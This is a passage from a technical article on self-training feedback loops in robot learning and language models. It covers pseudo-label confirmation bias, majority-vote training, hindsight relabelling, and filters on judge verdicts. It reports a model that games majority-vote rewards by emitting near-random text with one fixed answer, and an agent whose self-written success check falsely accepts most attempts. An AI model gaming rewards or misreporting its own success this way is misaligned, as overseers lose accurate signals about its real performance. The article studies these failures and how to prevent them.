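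4. The policy, trained on the same attempt, stops with a closed gripper more often. The judge now accepts more of these failures, and they supply more wrong labels.
5. The scores keep rising, so a stricter threshold introduced later, such as 90%, catches fewer of the mistakes.

The usual loss for yes-or-no labels shows why the score keeps rising. Write p for the judge's estimated probability of success, and y for the label, which is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one. If training could adjust the score of a single image directly, each update would change the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by

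η · (y − p),

where η is the step size. With η = 1, a score of 55% rises to 66%, 73% and 78% in the first three updates, and passes 90% after nine. An image that starts at 45%, and which the judge therefore rejects, falls below 10% in the same time. The judge becomes almost certain in both cases without learning anything new about where the cube was.

A 90% threshold from the start would have kept this image out of the training data, but not failures that the judge already scored above 90%. Using the probability as the label, instead of rounding it to 0 or 1, removes the push in this simple case because y then equals p. Real training methods may add other terms that make the predictions more certain.

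Shared weights can cause the same problem even if nobody trains the judge on purpose. For example, the steps-to-go network of Ghasemipour and colleagues learns to predict how many steps each image is from the end of a successful attempt. If the policy and judge had remained one network and training had continued with the original two objectives, accepted attempts that ended with a closed gripper would have trained it to predict zero steps to go for such images. Using a frozen copy as the judge prevents this.

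### Confirmation bias in image classification

The same feedback occurs when image classifiers train on their own labels. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) uses the term confirmation bias for a network's tendency to overfit to its own wrong labels. The network becomes more confident in its mistakes and harder to correct.

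One of their tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network started with 500 labelled images, trained on them briefly, and then predicted labels for tens of thousands of others. After every pass through the data, it replaced these labels with its latest predictions. The researchers knew the true classes, so they could measure how certain the network was about the images it got wrong:

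r = −(1/M) · Σ (1/C) · Σ log h,

where M is the number of wrongly classified images, C is the number of classes, and h is the probability the network gives to each class. The first sum runs over the images and the second over the classes. With ten classes, r is 2.30 if the network gives every class the same probability. It is 4.15 if the network gives one class 91% and the others 1% each. In the basic version of the method, r rose sharply during training.

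Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels, so that a picture might count as 70% cat and 30% lorry. This discourages the network from making extremely confident predictions. The second puts at least 16 truly labelled images in every batch of 100. With only 500 labelled images, a random batch would contain about one. The table shows the error on separate validation images.

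| Method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Basic self-training | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

With mixup already in use, guaranteeing 16 true labels per batch cut the error from 32.10% to 13.68%. The same change made little difference with 4,000 labels, when a random batch already contained about nine true labels. More repetition did not always help. With 500 labels, using 64 labelled images per batch gave an error of 19.40%, possibly because the network trained on the same few images too often.

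How well the remedies worked also depended on the network. A different architecture, Wide ResNet, still had an error of 29.50% with both. It had fitted wrong labels without properly learning the true ones. Randomly switching off parts of the network during training and varying the images' colours reduced the error to 10.94%.

Later work confirmed that self-training can stall or make a classifier worse. In *Enhancing Self-Training Methods*, Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues (2023) ran three rounds on several collections and reported the best result. Basic self-training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.66% to 86.85%, but lowered it from 63.9% to 62.24% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and where the starting classifier was least accurate. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also point out that a network's confidence is often a poor guide to whether its label is right, so they recalibrated the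 confidence scores against images with true labels before using them as a filter.

Updating the model that supplies the labels can help if the update uses outside evidence. In Pham, Dai and colleagues' *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), a teacher network labels images for a student network. Throughout training, the method tests the student on images with true labels and updates the teacher to discourage labels that worsened the student's results. Using true labels for 10% of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it reached 73.89% accuracy. Another method, which the team also used to help train the teacher, reached 68.07% on its own.

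### Models trained on their own votes

Language models offer a simple way to study a policy that judges its own outputs. The model answers a question several times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. The same weights produce both the answers and the majority vote, so each update to the model also changes the next vote.

A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, and gives another wrong answer 15% of the time. The judge draws a second answer from the same model and accepts the first if the two match, so it accepts an answer of probability p at rate p. After a perfect refit to the accepted answers, that answer's share is proportional to p². If the judge is updated with the model, this squaring repeats every round. If the second answer always comes from a frozen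 copy of the original model, the answer's share after each refit is instead proportional to its current share times its original p.

| Refits so far | True success, current model as judge | Judged success, current model as judge | True success, frozen copy as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 45.3% | 41.6% |
| 2 | 38.1% | 51.9% | 40.4% |
| 3 | 28.0% | 59.6% | 38.1% |
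| 4 | 13.2% | 77.1% | 35.6% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 95.6% | 33.0% |

True success first rises slightly because the rarer wrong answer disappears. The more common wrong answer then becomes dominant. The frozen copy doesn't prevent the decline because it favours the same wrong answer, but its bias toward that answer doesn't grow from round to round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a related result for reinforcement learning with majority votes: the probability of the answer the model initially favours approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

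An early rise followed by a collapse also occurred in real training. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, on its own majority votes. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. The team used three separate collections of problems for training and measured the model's accuracy on other competition problems.

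On two of the collections, the best results matched training with true answers. On the third and hardest, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as quickly as it did with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as agreement among the model's answers jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earned close to the maximum reward because the answers always agreed. The model also collapsed on one of the easier collections when training ran for more than two passes through the data.

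Training on only 30 problems did not cause a collapse. The model soon gave nearly the same answer to each problem every time, so the votes no longer provided much learning signal. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that a steady supply of new problems encourages the model to find a shortcut that works for all of them. Limiting training to the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse and let the model keep improving through three passes.

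#### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

The simplified example treats each question separately, whereas a real model learns from many questions at once. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest came from the other problems. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but training on the votes still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of those problems.

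The useful parts of the updates point in a similar direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of problems, B. Unrelated errors point in different directions and tend to cancel, so their sum grows only as √B. If the errors share a direction, their sum also grows in proportion to B, and a larger batch cannot average them out.

Wilson and colleagues changed some of the correct verdicts and compared the resulting update with one based on true labels. They measured the similarity by cosine, which is 1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they oppose each other. When they flipped 20% of the verdicts at random, the cosine stayed at about 1. When they flipped the same share by a rule that favoured short wrong answers over long correct ones, it fell to 0.29. When the rule flipped about 31%, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have made the model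 worse. Errors in the model's own majority votes behaved like the random ones.

Even so, votes were not a complete substitute for true labels. The team trained another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 20 steps and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. The accuracy of a single answer rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true labels. But the accuracy of the majority answer over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with true labels. Training on votes had mostly made the model give its usual answer more reliably. This matters in a loop because the majority answer is also the judge, which had improved much less than the policy.

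Training on votes also showed early signs of drift. The gap between the share of answers the vote accepted and the share that were correct grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, whereas with true labels it stayed at 9 to 10. Errors from successive steps also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The runs were too short to show whether the drift would eventually have caused a collapse.

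Other results are more favourable. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the model's majority answer to give more detailed training guidance than a simple reward does. The method matched reinforcement learning with true answers on new problems, and the majority vote became more accurate on benchmarks with room for improvement. Self-training can therefore work, although *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that even methods with safeguards against bad votes base the reward on the model's own answers.

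A self-judging robot may have more trouble than the results for majority votes suggest, because its judge's errors may be more closely related than those in the mathematics votes. If the judge makes mistakes about closed grippers, for example, they can recur across many tasks, which makes them more like the shared rule than the random flips.

### Label accuracy from round to round

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate a model's labels remained as it trained on them repeatedly. Small neural networks were given tasks that grew longer each round. The current network either labelled a long problem directly or solved shorter parts, which a fixed rule combined into a label. No judge decided whether the answers were correct, but each round's labels came from a network trained on the previous round's labels.

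In the addition task, the network started with numbers of up to seven digits and reached 23 digits after eight rounds. The rule split the numbers into blocks, added each pair of blocks and joined the results. This works for 1133 + 2244, where 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 give 3377. For 1160 + 2245, the second sum is 105, so joining the results gives 33105 instead of 3405. A filter discarded problems in which a digit had to be carried from one block to the next.

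The table compares the accuracy of the labels for each round's newest and longest problems. Arrows run from the first round to the last. In a second task, the network had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol, and in a third, it had to plan a route through connected rooms. In the fourth, a larger language model wrote sequences of Bash commands.

| Task | Whole problem labelled directly | Parts combined, no filter | Parts combined, with filter |
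|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0% in every round | 38.0% → 3.2% | Above 96% in every round |
| Longest run | 87.1% → 54.9% | 94.5% → 89.5% | Above 96% in every round |
| Routes | 0% in every round | 99.1% → 93.8% | No filter used |
| Bash commands | 7.9% → 0.5% | 90.6% → 80.6% | Filter rejected nothing |

The problems also became harder, so drift does not account for all of these declines. The rule caused most of the fall in unfiltered addition. In the last round, 83.5% of all new labels were wrong, and 83.3% would have been wrong even if the network had added every block correctly. Longer numbers have more blocks, so a carry can go wrong in more places. After training on these labels, the network averaged 33.5% accuracy on numbers of 8 to 23 digits, compared with 93.7% with the filter.

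The filter worked because it checked for a known fault in the labelling rule and did not depend on the network's confidence. It also did not need the correct answer to the full problem. A robot designer could use a similar check if, for example, they knew that the judge was unreliable whenever the gripper was still closed.

The route task gives clearer evidence of errors passing from one round to the next. The combining rule was always valid there, so every wrong label contained a wrong route through at least one room. Shin and colleagues started the same twelve-round schedule from networks of different quality. A network that initially solved 99.4% of single rooms produced wrong labels for 1.2% of the first round's two-room problems and 4.7% of the last round's 13-room problems. For a network that started at 79.9%, the figures were 38.1% and 77.1%. The stronger network's final accuracy averaged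 80.9% on problems of 2 to 13 rooms, compared with 19.4% for the weaker one. The gap between them widened partly because a longer route gives a weak network more chances to make a mistake.

Label accuracy doesn't always fall as tasks get harder. On questions that required several facts, a 9-billion-parameter language model's labels rose in accuracy from 65.2% to 70.5% over three rounds, while the questions grew from two steps to four.

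### A wrong verdict kept in memory

An agent can also pass on its errors without any change to its weights. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write control programs for robots. After each task, the agent saves useful code and notes in a library for use in later sessions.

In one part of the study, the agents practised in simulation without being told which tasks they would later perform and without receiving outside verdicts on their attempts. Each had to invent its own practice tasks and decide whether it had succeeded. In its first session, an agent based on Claude Opus 5 wrote a program to check whether it had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the program on sixteen attempts. Three of these were failures, and in all three the object happened not to have moved.

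These examples could not show whether the program would recognise an object that had moved to the wrong place. Even three typical failures would have been too few, because a test that accepts 63% of failures still has a 5% chance of rejecting three in a row.

The program labelled 699 later attempts as successes, and 91% of those labels were wrong. The agent also used the labels to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. A false positive therefore added a wrong entry to the record and also prevented further tries that might have revealed the mistake or led to a real success.

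The agent then saved the verdict in its memory as a fact, which carried over to every later session. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%. Two other runs with the same set-up but without this program reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

The faulty program may not explain the whole difference, since Wang and colleagues found that identical set-ups often gave very different results. In another part of the study, two runs with the same model differed by 20.9 points. But the hundreds of attempts that stopped too early show directly how the program limited what the agent could learn. The language model's weights never changed, so the case shows how an agent inherits an error, not how fine-tuning amplifies one. If someone had trained a policy on those 699 attempts, about nine in ten of its examples would have been failures.

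Memory can also preserve limits that an agent wrongly sets for itself. On a real two-armed robot, an agent based on Claude Fable 5.1 concluded that it could reach no further than 0.49 m with its gripper pointing straight down. It could have reached 0.56 m by tilting the gripper 15 degrees. Its final program failed in both test scenes beyond that limit. Across three agents, 87 of 116 failed or partly successful tests ended at a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen itself, usually after a single incident during practice. Such a rule is hard to correct because the agent no longer tries the actions that could disprove it.

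An inherited library can help or hurt an agent's performance. On the hardest set of simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% without a library, 42.4% with the one it had written, and 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5. In the failures that the team inspected, GPT-5.6 Sol kept adjusting thresholds and positions from earlier tasks even after they had failed in a new scene. The quality of the saved material evidently mattered more than whether the agent had a library.

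### Frozen and updated judges

Freezing the judge breaks the feedback loop because the judge is no longer trained on its own verdicts. Shafayat and colleagues tested this by having the original model vote once on every problem before training, then training the policy on the stored answers. Compared with using votes from the changing model, training was much more stable and the results were about as good. Wrong labels were not corrected, but they could not become more common.

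Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as those from the current one, but an update based on them contained much less of what the model would have learned from true labels. This may be because a stored answer gives no useful signal once the policy has stopped producing it. The result is compatible with that of Shafayat and colleagues, who compared long training runs rather than individual updates. The model may learn less per step from old labels, but using them may still be safer over hundreds of steps.

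A robot's frozen judge can also go out of date because of coverage shift, or because the camera moves, the lighting changes or someone replaces the objects. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested this with a monitor that raises an alarm before a robot's attempt fails. When conditions changed, a monitor whose final stage was refitted during use ranked failures better than a frozen one on four of five sets of simulated tasks. It also did better on recordings from real robots after an unannounced change of task or policy. Restarting from scratch at each change worked less well than continuing to refit, so the older data was still useful. This monitor only raises alarms, and the results do not show what would happen to a policy trained on its verdicts.

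A designer can update a judge and still prevent it from confirming its own verdicts. *EvoHIL* (2026) uses a classifier to recognise when a robot has finished its task, and updates the classifier while the robot works. Only attempts that a person has confirmed can become positive examples, which blocks the second step of the feedback described earlier.

Two further measures slow down any drift. A penalty discourages the new classifier from disagreeing with a frozen copy of the original. The classifier in use then moves only part of the way towards the newly trained one:

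weights in use = (1 − β) · old weights + β · new weights.

With β = 0.1, for example, a bad update would at first have a tenth of its full effect on the weights, although repeated bad updates would still add up. The negative examples are less certain than the positive ones because the system treats some attempts as failures without a person having checked them. Some of these may be successes, so this judge is more likely to become too strict than too lenient.

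## Relabelling failed attempts with a goal they did reach

Filtered imitation discards every attempt that the judge rejects, which wastes most of a weak robot's practice. Hindsight relabelling keeps those attempts and changes the goal to one the robot did reach. Suppose someone asks a robot to put a cup on a shelf, and it leaves the cup on the table. The attempt is still a good example of "put the cup on the table", so the system swaps in that instruction and leaves the images and actions unchanged. The policy then learns from the attempt as it would from any accepted one.

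Relabelling is valid because the instruction affects only which actions the policy chooses. A given arm movement leaves the cup in the same place whatever the instruction was.

### Goals that the robot can measure

The method began with goals such as positions, which a sensor or simulator can measure. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs a function φ that takes the full state of the robot and its surroundings and returns the goal achieved in that state. For the cup, φ might return its three coordinates. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, set out the procedure roughly as follows:

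1. The robot aims for a goal g, and the system stores every state and action.
2. For training, the system picks one step of the attempt and a later state s from the same attempt.
3. With some probability, it replaces g with φ(s), the goal the robot had reached by then.
4. It recalculates the reward for the new goal and updates its estimate of how good the action was.

Developers usually keep the original goal for one fifth or one ninth of the samples. Goal-conditioned supervised learning is simpler because it uses no reward and trains the policy to imitate the recorded action, given the goal φ(s) reached at a later step. The goal can also be an image, in which case φ returns the camera image from that later step.

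The new label is correct by construction because it comes from the state the robot reached, not from a model's prediction of whether the attempt succeeded. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two assumptions behind hindsight experience replay: the robot either reaches a goal or doesn't, and a known function gives the one goal that each state achieves. If the sensor is off by a centimetre, the label will be too, but a table won't be labelled as a shelf.

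If the goal is an image that the robot reached, the label is correct even when the cube is still in the closed gripper, and the policy learns nothing false about how to reach that image. But the image may not show whether the robot let go, so it is a poor way to specify a released cube.

### When the outcome was luck

A correct label can still mislead if chance affected the outcome. Suppose the cup is plastic, and the robot can either toss it at the shelf or carry it there. A tossed cup lands on the shelf 20% of the time and on the table otherwise. Carrying works 80% of the time, and otherwise the cup slips and stays on the table. The robot tries each method 100 times.

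| Action | Cup ends on the shelf | Cup ends on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Toss | 20 | 80 |
| Carry | 80 | 20 |

After relabelling, the data for "put the cup on the shelf" contain 20 tosses and 80 carries, all of which succeeded. The 80 tosses that missed are now examples of "put the cup on the table", so the shelf data no longer show that most tosses missed.

A policy that imitates these data will toss the cup in 20% of its shelf attempts. It will succeed in 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them, while carrying the cup every time would give 80%. Further rounds don't help if the robot practises both instructions equally often. When asked for the table, it tosses the cup 80% of the time, and a fifth of those tosses land on the shelf and are added to the shelf data. Half of all attempts are still tosses, so the next round gives 68% again.

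Filtered imitation with a perfect judge also copies lucky tosses, but it uses only attempts made under the shelf instruction. Each round would divide the ratio of tosses to carries by four, and success would reach 79% after three rounds. Relabelling does worse in this example because it keeps adding lucky results from attempts made under other instructions. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that repeated goal-conditioned supervised learning need not converge to the best policy in a wide class of random environments.

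Methods that estimate the value of each action can make a worse error, because they may rank the risky action above the safer one. If a toss takes 2 steps, carrying takes 10, and each step of delay reduces the reward by 10%, the values estimated from the shelf data are 0.9² = 0.81 for tossing and 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 for carrying. The true values, which account for how often each action succeeds, are 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.16 for tossing and 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 for carrying.

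Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derive the size of this distortion. In simplified form,

P(result | action, label) = P(result | action) · P(label | result) / P(label | action).

For a toss that lands on the shelf, this gives 0.2 · 1/0.2 = 1, so the relabelled data make a 20% chance look certain. Their method weights each example to cancel the ratio. Weighting alone can't add the missed tosses, which are never labelled with the shelf goal, so the method also pairs some attempts with randomly drawn goals. A missed toss is then sometimes paired with the shelf goal and given no reward.

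Keeping some original goals, as hindsight experience replay does, reduces the problem but does not remove it. Blier and Ollivier take a simple environment and add an action that moves the agent to a random place and freezes it there. Wherever the agent lands, the relabelled record shows this action as a direct route to that place. They prove that hindsight experience replay overestimates the value of this action for every goal, and in their experiment the agent learned to choose it every time.

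Schramm and colleagues found similar behaviour in simulated vehicles and robots. A car trained with ordinary hindsight replay learned to run a red light, but with the correction it learned to wait. A robot that threw a ball in occasional wind hit its target 55% of the time without the correction and 75% with it. A wheeled robot had to choose between a direct path that was sometimes blocked and a way round. In simulation, it kept driving into the obstacle without the correction and succeeded about half the time, but with the correction it nearly always succeeded. The physical robot succeeded in 4 out of 10 trials without the correction and 6 out of 10 with it, which is too few trials to tell the methods apart.

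More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) studied agents that imitate whatever actions preceded a desired reward in *You Can't Count on Luck*. In their gambling example, one action always earns 1, while another sometimes earns 1 but averages −2.5. Gambling produced a third of the attempts that earned 1, so an agent told to earn 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. A larger dataset would give a more precise estimate of that third, but the agent would still gamble about as often.

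They also prove when this kind of imitation is reliable. Knowing that an attempt reached the goal must reveal nothing extra about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. Placing a cup carefully roughly meets this condition, but landing it with a lucky toss doesn't. As a remedy, they group attempts by what the agent did and label each with its group's average reward. In Connect Four, this raised the average score from 0.80 to 0.99 out of 1.

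Many robot tasks involve little luck of this sort. Blier and Ollivier prove that hindsight experience replay has no such bias if the same action in the same state always has the same result and the agent can reach every goal from every starting point. In Schramm and colleagues' tests on three simulated arm tasks with predictable physics, the corrected and ordinary methods performed equally well. The risk is greater when a robot throws things, handles slippery objects or works around people.

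### More practice at what the robot already does

Relabelling only uses goals that the policy has already reached. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes this as an advantage, because the goals are easy at first and move closer to the intended ones as the policy improves. But if a robot is meant to put a cup on a shelf and leaves it on the table in 95 of 100 attempts, it gets 95 examples of the table and only 5 of the shelf. Even if all the labels are correct, the examples contain little about the intended task.

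A policy trained mostly on such data may also learn to ignore the instruction. If a cup in the picture nearly always appears with "put the cup on the table", the policy can predict the action from the picture alone. In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for wheeled robots on recorded drives with instructions added afterwards. It drove competently but largely ignored the instructions. They got better results by adding several other instructions for the same view, each paired with a different short movement generated by a simpler policy.

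Relabelling also doesn't show which actions would have put the cup on the shelf. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the instruction and replaces the actions. Its system generates alternative movements for a moment in a failed attempt, predicts the outcome of each, and trains the policy on the one with the best predicted outcome. Over several rounds on seven real-robot tasks, average success reached 81%, compared with 40% for a policy that only imitated demonstrations. However, the new actions are chosen using a model's predictions, unlike the actions in a relabelled attempt, which actually produced the recorded result.

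### Instructions written by a model

An instruction such as "put the cup on the table" is harder to relabel than a position, because sensors can't supply the new wording and a person or model has to describe what happened. *HIGhER* (2019) trained a network to write instructions for failed attempts and nearly matched ordinary hindsight replay. Newer systems use vision-language models, which can describe almost any scene but reintroduce the labelling errors that measured goals avoid.

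The model may label an attempt as a grasp when the gripper only hovered near the cup. It may also confuse two objects or describe an accident, such as the arm knocking a spoon aside on its way to the cup. Even an accurate description may not resemble a real request. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026), a paper on driving, points out that descriptions written afterwards can differ from what a passenger would have said in specificity, timing and what the speaker knew.

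Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, built several precautions into their relabelling. The robot makes eight attempts under one instruction. If at least two fail, a vision-language model is shown one failed attempt and a list of the objects present, and it outputs either a new instruction or "Nothing". The model is prompted to check for signs of contact, such as an object moving or tilting. In a second query, it judges all eight attempts against the new instruction and can output "unsure", which counts as half a reward. Training uses these rewards alongside the true results for the original task. In tests on a set of simulated tasks, removing any one of the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option made the method less effective.

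Relabelling worked well on a real arm with the task "put the green container in the bowl". The initial policy never succeeded and often picked up a roll of tape whatever the instruction was. Ordinary reinforcement learning treated those attempts only as failures, whereas relabelling turned them into examples of moving the tape. After 160 attempts, the success rate was 56% with relabelling and 22% without it. In both cases, a person judged success on the original task.

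For relabelling to work, the new instructions had to match the behaviour. In a simulated task of closing a microwave, the policy at first put a mug inside or pulled the door open, and relabelling helped it reach 94% success. When the team swapped the new instructions between groups but kept the attempts and rewards the same, success was 0%. By the end of training with the unswapped instructions, the policy no longer went for the mug when asked to close the door, so practising other behaviours with matching instructions had not made it confuse the tasks.

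The result may not carry over to filtered imitation. Xu and colleagues also tested a method that imitated each relabelled attempt, with an added term to help it tell instructions apart. On one set of simulated tasks, this imitation method had a 1.5% success rate after 20 training steps, compared with 22.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 29.1% for their own method. Their own method can lower the probability of actions that failed under the new instruction, and it keeps training on the original task.

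#### How accurate the labels are

Few studies measure how often model-written instructions are right, and the main ones use data from human-operated robots or existing collections of drives, not from a policy's own failures. *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) measured both label accuracy and the resulting policy's success. Its method, DIAL, fine-tunes a vision-language model on human descriptions and uses it to choose instructions for 80,000 demonstrations from a list of almost 19,000. The team varied how many instructions it kept, had people rate a sample, and tested each policy on 60 new instructions. Without the added labels, the policy succeeded 42.5% of the time.

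| Instructions kept | Number of labels | Accurate labels | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model probability at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |
| Model probability at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Best one per demonstration | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Best three per demonstration | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
| Model probability at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Best ten per demonstration | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |

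The policy could evidently benefit from a set of labels even when almost a third of them were wrong. It did slightly worse with the two least accurate sets than with no added labels, though with about 80 trials per policy these small losses could be due to chance. Those two sets were also among the largest, so the table doesn't show the separate effects of accuracy and quantity. The policy did about as well with the most accurate set as with the second most accurate, which had more than twice as many labels.

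DIAL's model and the people who wrote its training descriptions had only the first and last images of each demonstration, which showed where a can had ended up but not how the robot had moved it. Glossop and colleagues gave their model images from the whole drive, then had it remove instructions that contradicted the robot's recorded turns. Eleven people checked 220 of the resulting hindsight labels and found about 60% correct. The model was good at naming landmarks but often got the robot's movement relative to them wrong. One label described the robot moving along a path towards a building when it had left the path.

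Policies trained on these noisy labels still learned to follow many instructions, especially after the team added the alternative movements. But the recorded drives came without instructions, so the team had no policy trained on correct labels for comparison, and the experiment doesn't show how much the errors reduced performance.

### Keeping words out of the policy's training

SOAR avoids most of these language errors because its policy receives pictures from the image-editing model instead of the written instruction. During training on practice data, the system replaces the generated picture with an image the robot reached up to 12 steps later. The image-editing model and the vision-language model stay frozen, so a wrong verdict or instruction can't change how they process language.

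Zhou and colleagues checked 546 attempts by hand and found that the judge had accepted every success, but that 37% of the attempts it accepted were failures. If the judge wrongly accepts an attempt to open a drawer, a policy trained directly on language learns the failed movement as the way to "open the drawer". SOAR's policy learns only how the arm moved from one image to the next, so the training example is correct whether or not the drawer opened.

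The team tested this by training a second policy on the same data, using the written instruction instead of the image goal. The table shows average success on six tasks.

| Training data | Image goals | Direct language |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 33% | 0% |
| Plus accepted attempts from the same scene | 58% | 32% |
| Plus accepted attempts from all ten scenes | 65% | 28% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that image goals make much better use of practice data. The image-goal policy finished far ahead, but it also started ahead because its image-editing model already recognised many objects that were new to the language policy. The language policy gained more from same-scene data, 32 percentage points compared with 25. The image-goal policy gained more only when the data came from all ten scenes, and then only slightly. No policy in the comparison was trained on corrected instructions,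 so it is unclear how much of the final gap came from labelling errors.

The team also used DIAL's method to write new instructions for SOAR's attempts in one scene. The resulting policy failed completely on two tasks where SOAR's succeeded 80% and 70% of the time. Zhou and colleagues blame poor labels and the language policy's dependence on them. DIAL had worked well with demonstrations by skilled operators, and a robot's clumsy attempts are probably harder to describe.

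Image goals don't correct errors in how the frozen parts of the system interpret an instruction. If the instruction is to put a cube in the bowl but the image-editing model draws it held over the bowl, a better policy will hold the cube over the bowl more reliably. The judge also still selects which attempts enter the training data, so its errors can affect which movements the robot practises most.

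### Wrong actions and wrong meanings

A false positive and a bad relabel both pair an instruction with actions that don't carry it out. If the robot leaves the cup on the table and the judge accepts this as "put the cup on the shelf", the policy learns the wrong action for that instruction. If the robot moves a bowl and the relabelling model writes "put the cup on the table", the policy learns the wrong meaning of "cup".

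A false positive affects the task the robot was practising, and testing that task against true success can reveal the damage. A bad relabel can affect any instruction the model writes, including one that the robot used to follow correctly and that nobody is currently testing. The new label may also be further from the truth. A judge tends to accept failures that look like successes, so much of the movement may be useful, whereas an attempt that moved a bowl but was relabelled as moving a cup may contain nothing useful about cups.

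As with wrong verdicts, consistent mistakes are the main concern. If a model always calls the roll of tape "the green container", each round gives the robot more examples of picking up the tape when asked for the container. A judge based on the same model may then accept those attempts, as in the confirmation bias described earlier. Xu and colleagues use one model both to write the new instructions and to check them, so the check would probably miss this mistake.

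The drawer experiments of Luo and colleagues show how much a single word in the new label can matter. When the robot is told to open the middle drawer but opens the upper one, a correct relabel pairs the same scene with a different instruction and a different action. This kind of data teaches the policy to follow instructions. If the relabelling model can't tell the drawers apart and writes "open the middle drawer", the attempt goes back into the training data under its original instruction, as a false positive.

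## Deciding which attempts to let into the training data

A wrong verdict on an attempt can harm the policy only if the attempt enters the training set. Designers can add checks before that happens by requiring more certainty from the judge, asking it a better question or giving it more evidence. Nearly all of these checks also reject some real successes, which matters less when the robot can easily produce more.

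### Requiring more certainty

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure the judge was. A vision-language model gives a probability to each possible next word, so a designer can accept an attempt only if the probability of "yes" is above some threshold. *VLAW* does this, with a threshold of 0.8, because its judge, a version of Qwen3-VL-4B, accepted too many failures when it simply answered the question. The paper compares the threshold with the plain yes-or-no answer on 40 hand-labelled attempts.

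| Rule | Successes accepted | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Failures rejected | Failures among accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is "yes" | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 | 2 of 12 (17%) |

The threshold halved the share of failures in the accepted data, but it also excluded a third of the successes that the judge would otherwise have accepted. In the idealised loop, where each refit multiplies the odds of success by T/F, the threshold raises that factor from 1.5 to 4.1. These rates are rough because the sample contained only 18 failures.

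Replacing a rejected success took computing time but no robot time in this system. In each round, the robot made 50 real attempts per task, which the team labelled, and the world model generated another 500 for the judge to filter. After two rounds, the average success rate on five kinds of task had risen from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a policy trained only on the real successes. The team didn't train a policy with the looser rule, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the threshold.

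A threshold also can't catch the world model's mistakes. The team replayed recorded actions in the world model and compared 50 generated clips with what had happened in reality. When the model was trained only on expert demonstrations, it showed success in 11 of the 20 clips where the robot had failed. After training on the policy's own attempts, it showed success in only one of them. In such a clip the cube appears to be on the block, so even a perfect judge would accept it.

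### Stricter thresholds, a second camera and a grasp check

Guan and colleagues tested three safeguards in their stacking and tray experiments, using staged attempts to configure them before training:

- **Strict threshold.** They found the kind of failure that the judge accepted most often and raised the threshold until it accepted at most 5% of those failures.
- **Second camera.** If the judge accepted the usual image, it had to accept one from another camera too. They chose the camera that let through the fewest of these failures, among those from which the judge still accepted at least 75% of successes.
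- **Grasp check.** They asked the judge separately whether the gripper was holding the cube, and rejected the attempt if it answered "yes".

The grasp check is useful even though the judge already has the image, because some judges answered that the gripper was holding the cube and still accepted the attempt. GPT-6 Astra's answer about the grasp had almost no statistical relation to its verdict on either task.

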